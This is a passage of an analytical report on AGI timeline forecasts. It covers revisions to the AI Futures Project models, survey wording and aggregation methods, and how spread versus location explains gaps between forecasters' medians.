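In May 2025, Lifland revised both of the supplement's models and measured the effect of each change separately. The simpler model, "time-horizon extension", leaves out the gaps. It extends METR's trend in the length of coding tasks that AI can complete until the tasks reach the length required of a superhuman coder. The table shows how many months each change moved the median, with a plus sign for later.

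| Change | Time-horizon extension | Benchmarks and gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Better modelling of diminishing returns to research | +13 | +8 |
| Faster-than-exponential growth becomes likelier as tasks get longer | +5 | −1 |
| Uncertainty about software's share of progress | +3 | +2 |
| Higher estimate of software's share | −1 | −3 |
| New forecast of research staff | 0 | +4 |
| New forecast of compute | 0 | +2 |
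| Uncertainty about how quickly growth accelerates | +1 | +1 |

Two of the seven changes replaced a fixed number with a range. Together they moved the medians three or four months later, while the better treatment of diminishing returns alone added 8 to 13 months. Lifland ran 5,000 simulations for each change and estimated that the results were accurate to within a month or two, so the one-month effects could be noise. The individual effects do not add up exactly to the total shifts of 18 and 15 months.

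It makes sense that the effect of uncertainty was small. As with the amount of compute AGI needs, a wider range for one input moves the median date only by interacting with the other uncertain inputs. Lifland's model already had many of those, and adding one more range changed little.

The largest corrections after May were also unrelated to spread. The model's code contained a mistake in how it calculated AI's speedup of research between the present and the arrival of a superhuman coder. If AI made research 1.1 times as fast at the start and 8.5 times as fast at the end, Lifland meant the speedup halfway through to be 1.87, but the code made it 3.06. *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines*, from December 2025, reports that correcting this made the median nine months later. Together with the May changes, the correction moved Lifland's median in the simpler model from August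 2027 to November 2029 and cut the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to 30%. FutureSearch had used the same code to test its assumptions, so its model median was probably too early as well.

The group's next model gave later dates again. With every input set to its median, it put the superhuman coder in December 2031, five years later than the old time-horizon model did when it assumed accelerating growth. AI Futures Project attributes about two of those years to a smaller effect of AI on research before the superhuman coder arrives. The other three come in roughly equal parts from new estimates of the inputs, slower growth in compute and staff, and the computing power that experiments need. Both dates come from single runs with no uncertainty in the inputs, so wide uncertainty can't explain any of the five-year difference.

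### Criticism of the model

A long critique by a blogger who writes as titotal revealed the coding error. The forecasters paid him $500 for pointing out mistakes but rejected most of his other objections. They also paid $500 to another critic, Peter Johnson.

His broadest complaint was that the model had too many parts for so little data. METR's measurements covered only a handful of AI systems, and he showed that very different curves fit them about equally well. The forecasters agreed, but replied that a model with intuitive estimates is still better than intuition alone, and that leaving out a factor such as AI's effect on research would only force them to adjust for it by guesswork afterwards. That defence is reasonable, but relying on intuitive estimates limits what the simulations can show. The intervals in the gap table mostly reflect what a few people thought plausible, and the simulations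 calculate what those opinions imply.

Titotal also objected to the weight the forecasters gave to "superexponential" growth. Lifland gave a 45% chance that each doubling in the length of tasks AI can handle would take 10% less time than the last, even before AI sped up research. With a first doubling of 4.5 months, the doubling times add up to no more than 45 months, however many doublings remain. In this case, the model predicts that AI will be able to complete tasks of unlimited length within four years, whether today's AI can handle tasks of 15 minutes or 15 nanoseconds.

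The forecasters answered that the two numbers should change together, so if AI could manage only nanosecond tasks, the first doubling should also be slower. They also argued that growth must eventually become superexponential, because an AI that is better than people at everything can complete any task people can, however long. By December 2025 they thought they should have given superexponential growth a probability higher than 45%.

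Whoever is right, the assumption greatly affects the spread of the forecast. Lifland estimated how long a task a superhuman coder would have to complete on an extension of METR's tests, and his 80% interval ran from one month of human work to 1,200 years. Reaching those lengths from 15 minutes takes between 9 and 23 doublings. At a steady 4.5 months per doubling, they would take between 42 and 104 months, a range of about five years. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, they would take between 28 and 41 months, a range of about one year. We can therefore infer little about the width of a forecaster's date range from her uncertainty about what AGI requires, unless we also know how fast she expects AI to improve.

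The new model is just as sensitive to this assumption. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) criticises it for having 33 parameters and points out that one of them, which sets whether successive doublings become easier, could by itself move the date of full coding automation from 2028 to 2049. METR's alternative has eight parameters. Kokotajlo similarly checked his own forecast. With steady exponential growth and his other estimates unchanged, coding automation came five years later, in 2034. With the faster doubling time seen since 2024, it came in 2030.

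The comparison between insiders and generalists also depends on very few people. Lifland and Jurkovic attribute FutureSearch's dates to three forecasters and its gap estimates to two. The two groups' expertise also overlaps. Of the four FutureSearch forecasters listed by Schwarz and colleagues, one has a doctorate in AI and cognitive science, one has worked on AI alignment and one specialises in AI governance, while Lifland is a superforecaster. The exercise shows in unusual detail why some well-informed forecasters disagreed in April 2025, but it cannot establish that generalists as a group have later medians for the same reasons.

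## How survey questions and averaging shape a group's median

Surveys of hundreds or thousands of people are better evidence of what a group expects than the AI 2027 comparison is, but a group's median differs in kind from an insider's. Kokotajlo's median is the midpoint of one person's distribution. To get a group's median, researchers have to choose how to word the question, how to turn each person's few answers into a full distribution, and how to combine the distributions. Each of these choices can change the group's forecast, sometimes by decades, even if nobody's beliefs change.

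### Asking for a date or for a probability

The longest-running survey of this kind is the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which the research project AI Impacts ran in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the 2023 answers of 2,778 people who had recently published in leading AI venues. They forecast the arrival of "high-level machine intelligence", when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

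The survey team randomly gave each respondent one of two versions of the question. In the fixed-probabilities version, people said how many years it would take for the chance of machine intelligence to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. In the fixed-years version, they gave the chance that it would arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years. Someone with a clear probability distribution in mind would describe the same distribution in either version.

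The date with a 50% chance was 17 years away (2040) for the half of the sample who named dates and 34 years away (2057) for the half who named probabilities for fixed years. The survey's headline median of 2047 combines the two. The fixed-years version also gave later dates in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods says the team keeps using both versions because answers have proved sensitive to the wording.

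In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) published the raw answers from 2023. These are the medians for high-level machine intelligence.

| Question | Median answer |
|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 5 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 20 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 50 |
| Chance within 10 years | 10% |
| Chance within 20 years | 30% |
| Chance within 40 years | 50% |

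People who named dates put the 10% point five years away and the 50% point 20 years away. For people who named probabilities, those points were 10 and 40 years away. The two halves were random samples of the same researchers, yet changing the question doubled the wait at both points, adding five years at the 10% point and 20 years at the median. As with Kokotajlo's and Ord's forecasts, the larger gap at the median comes from stretching every wait, not from greater proportional spread.

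Changing the description of the milestone had an even larger effect. Another group of respondents in 2023 forecast when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people. Their combined forecast for a 50% chance was 2116, 69 years later than for every task. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two milestones ought to arrive at about the same time. Grace and colleagues don't know what explains the gap, but the questions also differed in other ways. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The people asked about occupations first forecast when four specific jobs would be automated, and then did the same for a job they expected to be among the last. Thinking of the hardest case first may well have pushed their dates later.

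AI Impacts published the latest round of its survey, *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*, in September 2026. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian press report, the median forecast was 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations. Respondents answered in December 2024, so their forecasts were 21 months old on publication and don't account for what AI systems achieved in 2025 and 2026. The survey also probably includes too few researchers from the frontier companies, which now publish less in the venues that AI Impacts uses to find respondents, so it is a poor guide to what insiders think.

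Wording also caused a dispute over the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, the Forecasting Research Institute's regular survey of AI experts, superforecasters and the public. The institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for AI progress by 2030, and asked panelists to forecast which scenario the average panelist would choose in 2030 as closest to reality. In a forum post, the institute wrote that the average expert saw a 23% chance of the rapid scenario, in which AI writes prize-worthy novels and outcompetes any software engineer. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* (2025) objects to presenting the answers as probabilities of the scenarios. The objection seems fair, because a world can be closer to the rapid scenario than to the moderate one without containing everything in the rapid description. The 23% figure could therefore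 overstate the chance that experts gave to the scenario itself.

### Fitting a curve to three answers

Each respondent to the AI Impacts survey gave only three points on a probability curve. To combine answers to different versions of the question, Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a right-skewed curve with adjustable shape and scale, to each person's three points. They chose the curve with the smallest total squared difference between its probabilities and the person's, then averaged the curves across respondents.

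A gamma curve has two adjustable numbers, so it can match any two of a respondent's answers but usually not all three. Adamczewski found that when the curve could not fit all three, it often matched two closely and missed the third badly. The badly missed answer was always the 10% or 90% answer, never the 50% answer. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave it 99.98%, reducing the chance of a longer wait from one in ten to about one in 5,000.

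These errors mostly disappear in the average. Adamczewski replaced the gamma distribution with flexible curves that pass through all three answers, and tried several other standard distributions, but the group forecast barely changed. The choice of curve therefore does not explain the survey's median of 2047.

The choice of curve matters much more for the late tail of an individual's forecast, which often lies beyond the dates the survey covered. Suppose one person gives the three median answers from the fixed-years version: 10% within 10 years, 30% within 20 and 50% within 40. A gamma and a lognormal distribution can both match the first and last answers exactly and come close to the second, at 24% and 26% respectively. But they differ widely at later dates, for which she gave no answers. Her 90th percentile is about 105 years away on the gamma and 160 on the lognormal, and her chance of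 a wait longer than 200 years is under 1% on the gamma and 7% on the lognormal.

The same caution applies to very late dates for a group. With the original method, the group's estimated chance that machines can do every occupation does not reach 80% until 2843. Half the sample gave probabilities only for the next 50 years, so their later probabilities came from the fitted curves, though some respondents named dates centuries away.

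### Three ways to combine forecasts

There are several ways to combine the forecasters' curves. For each date, one method takes the median of everyone's probabilities of arrival by then. Taking the median of everyone's dates for each probability gives the same group curve.

Another way to combine forecasts is to average the cumulative probabilities. If forecaster *i* gives a probability F*ᵢ*(*t*) of arrival by date *t*, the group's probability is the sum of the F*ᵢ*(*t*) divided by *n*, the number of forecasters. AI Impacts uses this method.

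The geometric mean of odds converts each probability *p* to odds, *p*/(1 − *p*), multiplies the *n* odds together and takes the *n*th root. If the result is *o*, the group's probability is *o*/(1 + *o*).

The table applies all three methods to three invented forecasters, with straight lines between the stated dates to find the medians.

| | By 2030 | By 2040 | By 2060 | Median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
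| Forecaster A | 50% | 80% | 95% | 2030 |
| Forecaster B | 10% | 40% | 70% | 2047 |
| Forecaster C | 1% | 10% | 40% | after 2060 |
| Median of answers | 10% | 40% | 70% | 2047 |
| Average of probabilities | 20% | 43% | 68% | 2045 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 9% | 40% | 76% | 2046 |

The group's median barely depends on how the forecasts are combined, but its chance of AGI by 2030 is twice as high with the average as with either alternative. Suppose an insider gives AGI a 20% chance by 2030 and has a median of 2036. Compared with the average, she agrees with the group about the near term and differs only about later years, as if the group were just less certain. Compared with the median of the same forecasts, she thinks AGI by 2030 is twice as likely as the group does.

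Real surveys show the same difference. Among the people who gave probabilities in 2023, the average chance of high-level machine intelligence within ten years was 18%, but the median was 10%. For 40 years, the two were close, at 55% and 50%. For the automation of every occupation within 50 years, the average was 25% and the median 10%. For early dates, most people give low probabilities and a minority give high ones, which pulls the average up. For later dates, a minority of sceptics pull it down. Averaging therefore produces a wider group distribution than taking the median does, and Adamczewski found this pattern for every milestone he examined.

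He preferred the median, though with very low confidence that it was an improvement. He also gave the questions about tasks and occupations equal weight because he thought they describe much the same event. His combined forecast gives a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The 50% date is later than 2047 mostly because he included the occupations question, which people who cite the survey usually ignore. Of the seven papers he found that quoted either result, six quoted only the tasks result.

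Averaging people's dates instead of their probabilities gives useless results. In the occupations question, a few people gave such enormous numbers that the mean time until a 50% chance was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70.

### How much weight to give extreme answers

The geometric mean of odds differs from the median and the average mainly in how it treats extreme probabilities. If forecaster C lowers her probability of AGI by 2030 from 1% to 0.1%, the median of the three forecasts stays at 10% and the average stays at about 20%, but the geometric mean falls from 9% to under 5%. A group forecast should probably reflect a tenfold change in someone's odds, and the average barely does.

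Whether to use that information depends on how far one trusts the person who gave it. A practised forecaster who says 0.1% may have good reason to distinguish it from 1%. Many survey respondents have no such practice, and some simply answer 0% or 100%. A single 0% makes the geometric mean zero, unless someone else says 100%, which leaves the mean undefined. To use the method on the survey, Adamczewski had to replace extreme answers with milder ones, and the result depended heavily on where he set the limits. When he raised everything below 10% to 10% and lowered everything above 90% to 90%, the result was close to the ordinary average. He thought those limits far too strict, given that the survey itself had asked people for their 10% and 90% dates.

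Samotsvety, a small group of forecasters with strong records in forecasting competitions, deals with the problem by dropping the most extreme forecasts and taking the geometric mean of the remaining odds. For example, suppose five members give AGI a 50%, 20%, 10%, 5% and 0.1% chance of arriving by some date. The geometric mean of all five odds corresponds to a 6% chance. Without the highest and lowest forecasts, it corresponds to 10%. The ordinary average of all five percentages is 17%.

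Trimming the highest and lowest forecasts stops one overconfident sceptic from pulling down the group's probability. It also removes the member who thinks AGI is as likely as not, who may be the only one who shares the insiders' view. With three forecasters, trimming leaves only the middle answer, which is the median. Trimming is a sensible compromise for a few experienced forecasters, but their near-term probability is not comparable with one from AI Impacts, because the averaging method alone could make them differ by nearly a factor of two.

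### Doubt within forecasters and disagreement between them

A group's distribution can be wide because each member is unsure or because confident members disagree. The average of their probabilities does not show which. Suppose AGI can arrive only in 2030, 2040, 2050 or 2060, and a group's average forecast gives each date a 25% chance. The table shows four groups with this average. It splits the variance, the average squared distance from the mean date, into the part due to uncertainty within each forecast and the part due to disagreement between forecasts.

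| Members' forecasts | Doubt | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone gives 25% to each date | 100% | 0% |
| Half choose 2030 or 2050, half 2040 or 2060 | 80% | 20% |
| Half choose 2030 or 2040, half 2050 or 2060 | 20% | 80% |
| A quarter are certain of each date | 0% | 100% |

In the middle rows, each member considers her two dates equally likely. The average describes what any member believes only in the first group. In the last group, nobody is uncertain.

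*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) found that uncertainty within each expert's forecast accounted for 49% of the variation in the panel's forecasts, and disagreement between experts for 51%, across all the questions that let people express uncertainty. On many questions, the experts gave a 25th and 75th percentile as well as a median. Murphy and colleagues used these forecasts to build "pooled distributions", which represent the full range of outcomes that the average expert predicts, and then measured how much each source contributed to the variation. The result depends partly on assumptions, since a few percentiles do not determine the rest of a person's distribution.

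The 49% figure covers the panel's first three surveys, on subjects such as electricity use, mathematics benchmarks and AI assistance at work. The panel gave its AGI dates later, in spring 2026, and the split for those could be different. If the split is similar and "variation" means variance, the pooled distribution's standard deviation is about 1.4 times that of a typical member's distribution.

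The difference is much larger when forecasters disagree more. Suppose three forecasters each have a narrow lognormal distribution (σ = 0.5), with median waits of 5, 15 and 45 years. The table gives the group's forecast in years under each method.

| Method | Chance within 5 years | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of probabilities | 17% | 3.8 | 15 | 59 |
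| Median of answers | 1.4% | 7.9 | 15 | 28 |
| Geometric mean of odds | 0.4% | 9.3 | 15 | 24 |

Each forecaster's 90th percentile is 3.6 times her 10th. Averaging their answers gives the group a 90th percentile 15 times its 10th, which corresponds to a σ more than twice that of any forecaster. Taking the median of their answers removes the disagreement between them, because the group's curve is then the middle forecaster's. Neither method moves the group's median, because the three forecasters' medians are evenly spaced in ratios. If the most sceptical forecaster became more sceptical, the average's tail would lengthen and its median would move only slightly.

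When Adamczewski combined the 2023 AI Impacts survey's questions about tasks and occupations, the middle half of respondents gave full automation anywhere from a 1% to a 60% chance by 2048. Readers of the survey's charts could easily miss this disagreement, because the narrow band around the average curve shows only how precisely the survey measured that average. A band containing 95% of the individual curves would cover almost the whole chart. Part of the disagreement comes from the questions, since people who answered different versions gave such different dates. Adamczewski notes that a purist might call expert opinion unstable rather than divided.

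A group's averaged curve will tend to look less certain than one insider's 80% interval, even if each member of the group is as confident as the insider. To find out whether generalists really have wider distributions, an analyst would need their individual percentiles, or at least the median of their answers at several percentiles, for the same question the insider answered.

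## Whether forecasters should hold broad distributions

A group's averaged distribution can be wide even if every member is confident. Toby Ord thinks this width is a reason for each member to hold a broad distribution too. Other forecasters widen theirs because they distrust their models, or because they think humility requires it. Any of these reasons can justify a wide distribution, but none leads to a late median without further assumptions.

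### Learning from disagreement

In a Forethought essay, Ord argues that forecasters should hold broad distributions because well-informed people still disagree about when AI will transform the world. These people come from different fields, and no one person can judge all their evidence. When a forecaster disagrees with someone equally capable, the other person has the better judgment about half the time. Holding a narrow distribution therefore means giving those peers very little chance of being right, which Ord considers unreasonable. He adds that many of those who disagree hold broad distributions themselves. In Epoch AI's 2023 summary of leading forecasts, every 80% interval was at least 50 years wide.

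Ord suggests that mixing the 2023 forecasts of Kokotajlo, Cotra and Erdil would be a reasonable approach. The table shows how mixing changes the forecasts of two invented forecasters, each with a lognormal distribution (σ = 1), if each gives the other's view the same weight as their own. The last three columns show waits in years.

| | Chance within 2 years | 10th percentile | Median | 90th percentile |
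|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early forecaster | 24% | 1.1 | 4 | 14 |
| Late forecaster | 0.6% | 6.7 | 24 | 86 |
| Equal mixture | 13% | 1.7 | 9.8 | 56 |

The mixture is proportionally much wider than either forecast, but adopting it moves the early forecaster's median almost six years later and the late forecaster's 14 years earlier. The early forecaster gets a longer late tail but halves her chance of AGI within two years, and the late forecaster's late tail gets shorter.

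Deferring to peers can widen a forecaster's distribution at both ends if some of them expect earlier dates than she does and others expect later ones. This happened to the reader of Ord's essay who gave an even chance that AI research would be fully automated within five years. That reader usually publishes numbers close to the view they would hold without deferring, to avoid "deference cascades" in which people defer to opinions that already reflect deference. This is a sensible precaution for anyone who takes Ord's advice. If every forecaster published only the forecast they reached after deferring, the forecasts would look alike, and newcomers would see much less disagreement than there is.

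The result also depends on who counts as a peer. In 2021, when Lifland's median was 2060, he generally assumed that people interested in AI and AI safety were biased or selected towards short timelines. An insider can just as easily discount superforecasters who have never studied AI. Superforecasters also differ among themselves. According to a comment on *Timelines to Transformative AI*, the members of Samotsvety, many of them superforecasters, had shorter timelines than AI experts. Two forecasters can both follow Ord's advice and reach very different medians if one defers to Samotsvety and the other to the academics in the AI Impacts survey.

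Ord's argument works only if the peers disagree about the same event. He compares AGI to a cloud around a mountain, which hikers can plan for even though they can't say exactly when they have entered it. He describes his own milestone by examples, such as AI that could take over from humanity, has made half of people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the rate of technological progress. One reader thought AI that could take over might come years after AI that met the other two descriptions. Another replied that AI capable of those two would probably speed up work on AI algorithms more than a hundredfold, so vastly superhuman AI would soon follow. If the first reader is right, people who agree about how AI will develop could still give dates years apart because they have different milestones in mind, and mixing their forecasts would exaggerate their uncertainty about any one milestone.

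Some of the disagreement is only about emphasis. People worried about very capable AI stress that it could arrive within a few years, and more conservative people stress that 10 to 20 years is more likely. Ord notes that both statements are true under his own distribution.

Real disagreement remains even when the event is precisely defined. Anthropic has predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defines the term more exactly, so that the prediction can be tested, and puts the chance that it comes true at around 6%.

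The disagreement may also be less lasting than Ord's argument suggests. Ord himself reports that Kokotajlo's distribution moved later and Erdil's moved earlier between 2023 and March 2026. He also cites Helen Toner's observation that many people with "long" timelines now expect human-level AI in 10 or 20 years, whereas "long" used to mean no sign of it within 30. Kokotajlo's distribution has since moved earlier again, so the two may not keep converging.

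Ord makes a good case against nearly ruling out dates that many informed people expect, but he does not show where a forecaster's median should be. His own median of 2038 doesn't follow from having a broad distribution, since Kokotajlo's March forecast was almost as broad in proportional terms and had a median of 2030.

### Allowing for errors in a model

A forecaster who agrees with all her peers could still be wrong if they all rely on the same faulty model. In December 2025, Lifland and Kokotajlo each used his own inputs in the AI Futures Project's new model, and they adjusted the results in different ways.

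Lifland moved his median for an automated coder from late 2030 to mid-2032 and his 90th percentile from 2062 to 2085, to allow for unknown mistakes and data shortages. His experience with *AI 2027* supported this adjustment. He had also set that forecast later than his model's, and by December 2025 he thought the later date looked more accurate.

Whether Lifland widened the model's distribution or shifted it later depends on how far he moved the 10th percentile. His adjusted 10th percentile was mid-2027. If the model's was also mid-2027, he kept the early date fixed and widened the distribution, which moved the median later. If the model's was about four months earlier, he lengthened the waits to both the 10th percentile and the median by a third, so the early half of his distribution was proportionally no wider than before.

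AI Futures Project's December post gives one clue to the model's 10th percentile. With Lifland's inputs, the new model gave a 9% chance that a superhuman coder would arrive before the old time-horizon model's median date, in 2027. An automated coder doesn't have to be as efficient as a superhuman coder, so the 10th percentile for its arrival should be no later than about the end of 2027, which fits both readings.

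The half of Lifland's forecast beyond the median certainly widened, as the 90th percentile went from about seven times as far away as the median to nine times as far. But he said he moved the median because he expected slower progress, so the change seems better described as a shift with a longer tail. The shift also now looks like a move in the wrong direction, since by November 2026 he and his colleagues thought an even more capable system would probably arrive in 2027.

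Kokotajlo kept his median where it was but gave more probability to both earlier and later dates, with a 9% chance of "things going crazy" by the end of 2026 and a somewhat greater chance that AGI would take decades. He felt that full automation of coding could not be more than five years away, and he had private information that suggested earlier dates. But he also suspected his intuitions were wrong, and he thought erring on the side of caution meant choosing later dates.

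The table illustrates the two approaches with invented numbers. A forecaster's model gives a lognormal distribution with a median of five years and σ = 0.8, and she thinks there is a 30% chance that the model is badly wrong. In the second row, she has no idea whether the model's median would be too early or too late if it is wrong, so for that case she uses a wider distribution (σ = 1.5) with the same median. In the third row, she thinks that if the model is wrong, AGI is probably harder to build than it implies, so the wider distribution has a median of 20 years.

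| | Chance within 1 year | Median wait | 90th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 2% | 5 | 14 |
| May be wrong in either direction | 6% | 5 | 18 |
| If wrong, probably too early | 2% | 6.4 | 40 |

The last two rows have the same amount of doubt, but the median moves only in the third row, where she also assumes that AGI is further away.

Doubt about a model can also lead a forecaster to earlier dates. In January 2026, AI Futures Project reported that Lifland's median for TED-AI, the milestone his group treats as AGI, was about a year and a half earlier than the model's. He thought the model made progress after the automated coder too slow because it leaves out the automation of hardware research and of the wider economy. A commenter on *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) noted that getting from an automated coder to superintelligence took five years in the model's middle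 run. Lifland's own median for that step was two years.

Many generalists have distrusted models by forecasting later dates, as Lifland did with the automated coder. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* put forecasts from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament into an Epoch AI model that estimates AGI's computing requirement from measured trends instead of biology. The forecasters' overall dates were later than the dates the model gave with some of their own inputs. They may have had good reasons to distrust the model, but a general sense that models can be wrong would not explain why they gave almost no weight to the chance that its dates were too late.

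Allowing for errors in both directions doesn't change the median if early and late errors are equally likely. It does extend the range of dates further late than early, because AGI can't arrive in the past. Suppose a model predicts a wait of five years, and the forecaster thinks the true wait could be anywhere from a quarter of that to four times as long. Her range runs from 15 months to 20 years, so it extends less than four years before the model's date and 15 years after it, but each side has half the probability and the median is still five years.

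Uncertainty moves a forecaster's median later if she measures her model's possible error in years and that error is large compared with the predicted wait. If her model predicts artificial general intelligence in five years, but she thinks it could be up to ten years off in either direction, with every error equally likely, her range runs from five years ago to 15 years from now. A quarter of that range is in the past. Once she discards that quarter, her median is 7.5 years away instead of five.

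A forecaster may also trust her model less for years further in the future. The AI Futures Project's rule of thumb is that a trend will last about as long again as it has lasted so far, so the group would extrapolate its main trend for a few years but would not confidently extrapolate it for thirty. Someone who trusts a model until 2030 but not until 2045 should keep the early percentiles where they are and spread out the late ones. This has little effect on a median of 2029 but could make a median of 2040 much earlier or later.

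Checking one model against another removes only some of this doubt. METR found that the AI Futures model's conclusions were "fairly robust to simplifications". But METR's simpler model still depends on what METR considers the two main uncertainties: how to measure algorithmic progress, and how effective compute translates into the share of real work that AI can do. One reader called the simpler model implausibly confident that AI research would be almost completely automated before 2040. A model with fewer inputs may give a narrower distribution just because it includes fewer sources of uncertainty.

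### Humility cuts both ways

Some people defend late medians by arguing that forecasters should be humble about a technology nobody understands. In an older online discussion of AGI timelines, one commenter replied that a late median implies near certainty that AGI isn't coming soon. Another answered that an early median implies high confidence that it isn't coming later, so "any point about humility cuts both ways".

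The first claim is too strong. Someone could give AGI a 40% chance of arriving in the next five years and a 60% chance of arriving after 2060, which puts the median after 2060. Even an ordinary lognormal, if wide, can have a late median and a real chance of early arrival, as the calculations with a fixed median showed.

The reply does refute the argument that, because nobody can predict AGI, it almost certainly isn't coming soon. It also shows what is wrong with a common use of late medians, in which people admit they are very uncertain and then plan as if the early dates had no probability. Ord compares this to a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't, because experts also consider it credible that it won't.

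The reply doesn't refute a late median if the forecast also gives a substantial chance of early arrival, or if it rests on specific reasons to expect slow progress, like those FutureSearch gave. A forecaster with such reasons may be wrong about them, but the charge of false humility doesn't apply, because she isn't appealing to humility.

Humility is also a reason to doubt some early forecasts. In February 2025, Dario Amodei said that AI comparable to a country of geniuses in a datacenter might arrive by 2026 or 2027, and "almost certainly no later than 2030". This forecast leaves very little probability for the late dates that many informed people expect, so it needs strong evidence about AI, just as a confident late forecast does.

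Which distribution best expresses humility is also unclear. A commenter in the same discussion pointed out that no distribution can spread probability evenly over infinite time, so a forecaster who wants to assume as little as possible still has to choose a scale. Two choices that both seem to admit ignorance can give medians 40 years apart. If she spreads her probability evenly over the next 100 years, her median is 50 years away and her chance of AGI within four years is 4%. If she gives equal probability to each doubling of the wait between one year and 100 years, her median is ten years away and her chance of AGI within four years is 30%.

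One commenter said that an appeal to humility would justify a hundred-year median for any technology that did not yet exist, including better solar panels and AI that makes five-minute videos. Another replied that those technologies had working precursors and obvious next steps, while no program yet had the general intelligence of a toddler, a cat or even a bee. This lack of precursors is a reason to expect a long wait, and forecasters can test the claim against later AI systems. A forecaster can keep part of the appeal to humility by starting from a simple estimate, such as Davidson's, and distrusting long arguments for moving far from it, but she then has to defend the starting estimate.

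### Whether past misses call for wider or earlier forecasts

The best way to test whether forecasters' intervals are too narrow would be to compare them with events. An 80% interval should contain the outcome four times out of five, and misses should fall about equally often on each side. If forecasters are too confident, events will come both earlier and later than their intervals allow, whereas if their intervals are wide enough but in the wrong place, nearly all the misses will be on one side. Nobody can score AGI forecasts yet, so the evidence comes from lesser milestones.

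One of the clearest misses comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, where superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would reach gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. AI systems did so in July 2025. This miss alone proves little, because events with a 2.3% chance do sometimes happen, but it was not the only one. In July 2022, Lifland wrote that he and the crowd had "badly underestimated" AI progress on MATH, a test made up of competition problems, and MMLU, a test that covers many academic subjects.

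A miss of this kind does not show how to correct a forecast. Suppose someone in 2022 gave an AI achievement a 2.3% chance within three years, and her median was 13 years away. A lognormal that fits both numbers has a σ of about 0.73. She could have raised the three-year chance to 10% either by keeping her median and using a larger σ, or by keeping σ and moving her median earlier.

| | σ | Chance within 3 years | Median wait | 90th percentile |
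|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original forecast | 0.73 | 2.3% | 13 | 33 |
| Wider, same median | 1.14 | 10% | 13 | 56 |
| Earlier, same spread | 0.73 | 10% | 7.7 | 20 |

The event fits both corrected forecasts equally well, but their 90th percentiles are 36 years apart. To choose between them, she would need to know whether her other forecasts missed in the same direction.

Lifland chose to move his forecast earlier. In 2021, he gave transformative AI roughly a 10% chance by 2036 and a 50% chance by 2060. After the misses on MATH and MMLU, he raised the chance by 2036 to about 20% and moved his median to about 2050. A lognormal fitted to either pair of figures has a σ of about 0.8, so he shortened the wait at every percentile but left the proportional spread almost unchanged. The shift was still too small, since by mid-2024 his median for AGI was 2035, and in 2021 he had given transformative AI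 only about a 10% chance by 2036.

The Metaculus forecasts changed even more. According to Ord, the average forecast wait for AGI fell from about 50 years to about five within a five-year period, so the expected date moved to about ten years after the first forecast. Someone who started with a median wait of 50 years and σ = 1 would have given AGI a 5% chance of arriving within those ten years. The new date is still only a forecast, however, and could be wrong too.

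Generalist forecasters have recently erred mostly by expecting progress to be too slow, so they should make their forecasts earlier more than they should widen them. A wider distribution around the same median would have made the actual progress less surprising, but the forecasters would still have expected it to be slower.

The insiders' record is more mixed. Moravec's 1988 prediction of human-level AI by 2010 was far too early. In August 2026, Lifland and colleagues estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the pace in *AI 2027*, and Todd found company leaders slightly too optimistic over the past eighteen months. But by November the estimated speed-up of AI research was far larger than Kokotajlo's group had expected. Intervals that are too narrow would be expected to produce misses in both directions, so this record supports widening the insiders' forecasts more than it supports moving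 them earlier or later.

This evidence covers fewer independent cases than it seems to, because the same advances in AI improved scores on both mathematics competitions and academic tests. A forecaster who underestimated those advances would be wrong about several milestones at once. Test results also do not carry over directly to AGI. Someone who thinks AI's main weakness is long projects with vague goals could have forecast its success at the Mathematical Olympiad years too late and still have good reason to move her AGI median by much less than that error.

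## How much of the gap between generalists and insiders is spread

To find out why two current medians are twenty years apart, one has to compare the forecasts at an early percentile as well as at the median. Past errors can show which forecasters expected too little progress, but not why the current medians differ.

### Splitting a gap between medians

As in the comparison of Ord and Kokotajlo, the method is to choose an early percentile that both forecasters have given, such as the 10th. The gap between their dates at that percentile is the location difference, and the rest of the gap between their medians is the spread effect.

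Let *e* and *m* be the insider's waits until the early percentile and the median, and let *E* and *M* be the generalist's. In years, the gap is

*M* − *m* = (*E* − *e*) + [(*M* − *E*) − (*m* − *e*)],

where the round brackets hold the location difference and the square brackets hold the spread effect. In ratios, it is

*M*/*m* = (*E*/*e*) × [(*M*/*E*) ÷ (*m*/*e*)].

Logarithms turn this product into a sum, so each factor's share of the gap is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of *M*/*m*.

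How much of the gap is due to spread can depend on whether it is measured in years or ratios. Suppose the insider's 10th percentile is two years away and his median is five, while the generalist expects everything to take three times as long, so her figures are six and fifteen. In years, the difference between their 10th percentiles accounts for four of the ten years between their medians, and spread accounts for the other six. In ratios, spread accounts for none of the gap, because both medians are 2.5 times the 10th percentile. That seems right, since the two forecasters differ only in how fast they expect progress to be. If she instead expected a fixed delay of ten years, measuring in years would be better. Most of the disagreement about AGI is about the speed of progress, so ratios deserve more weight here.

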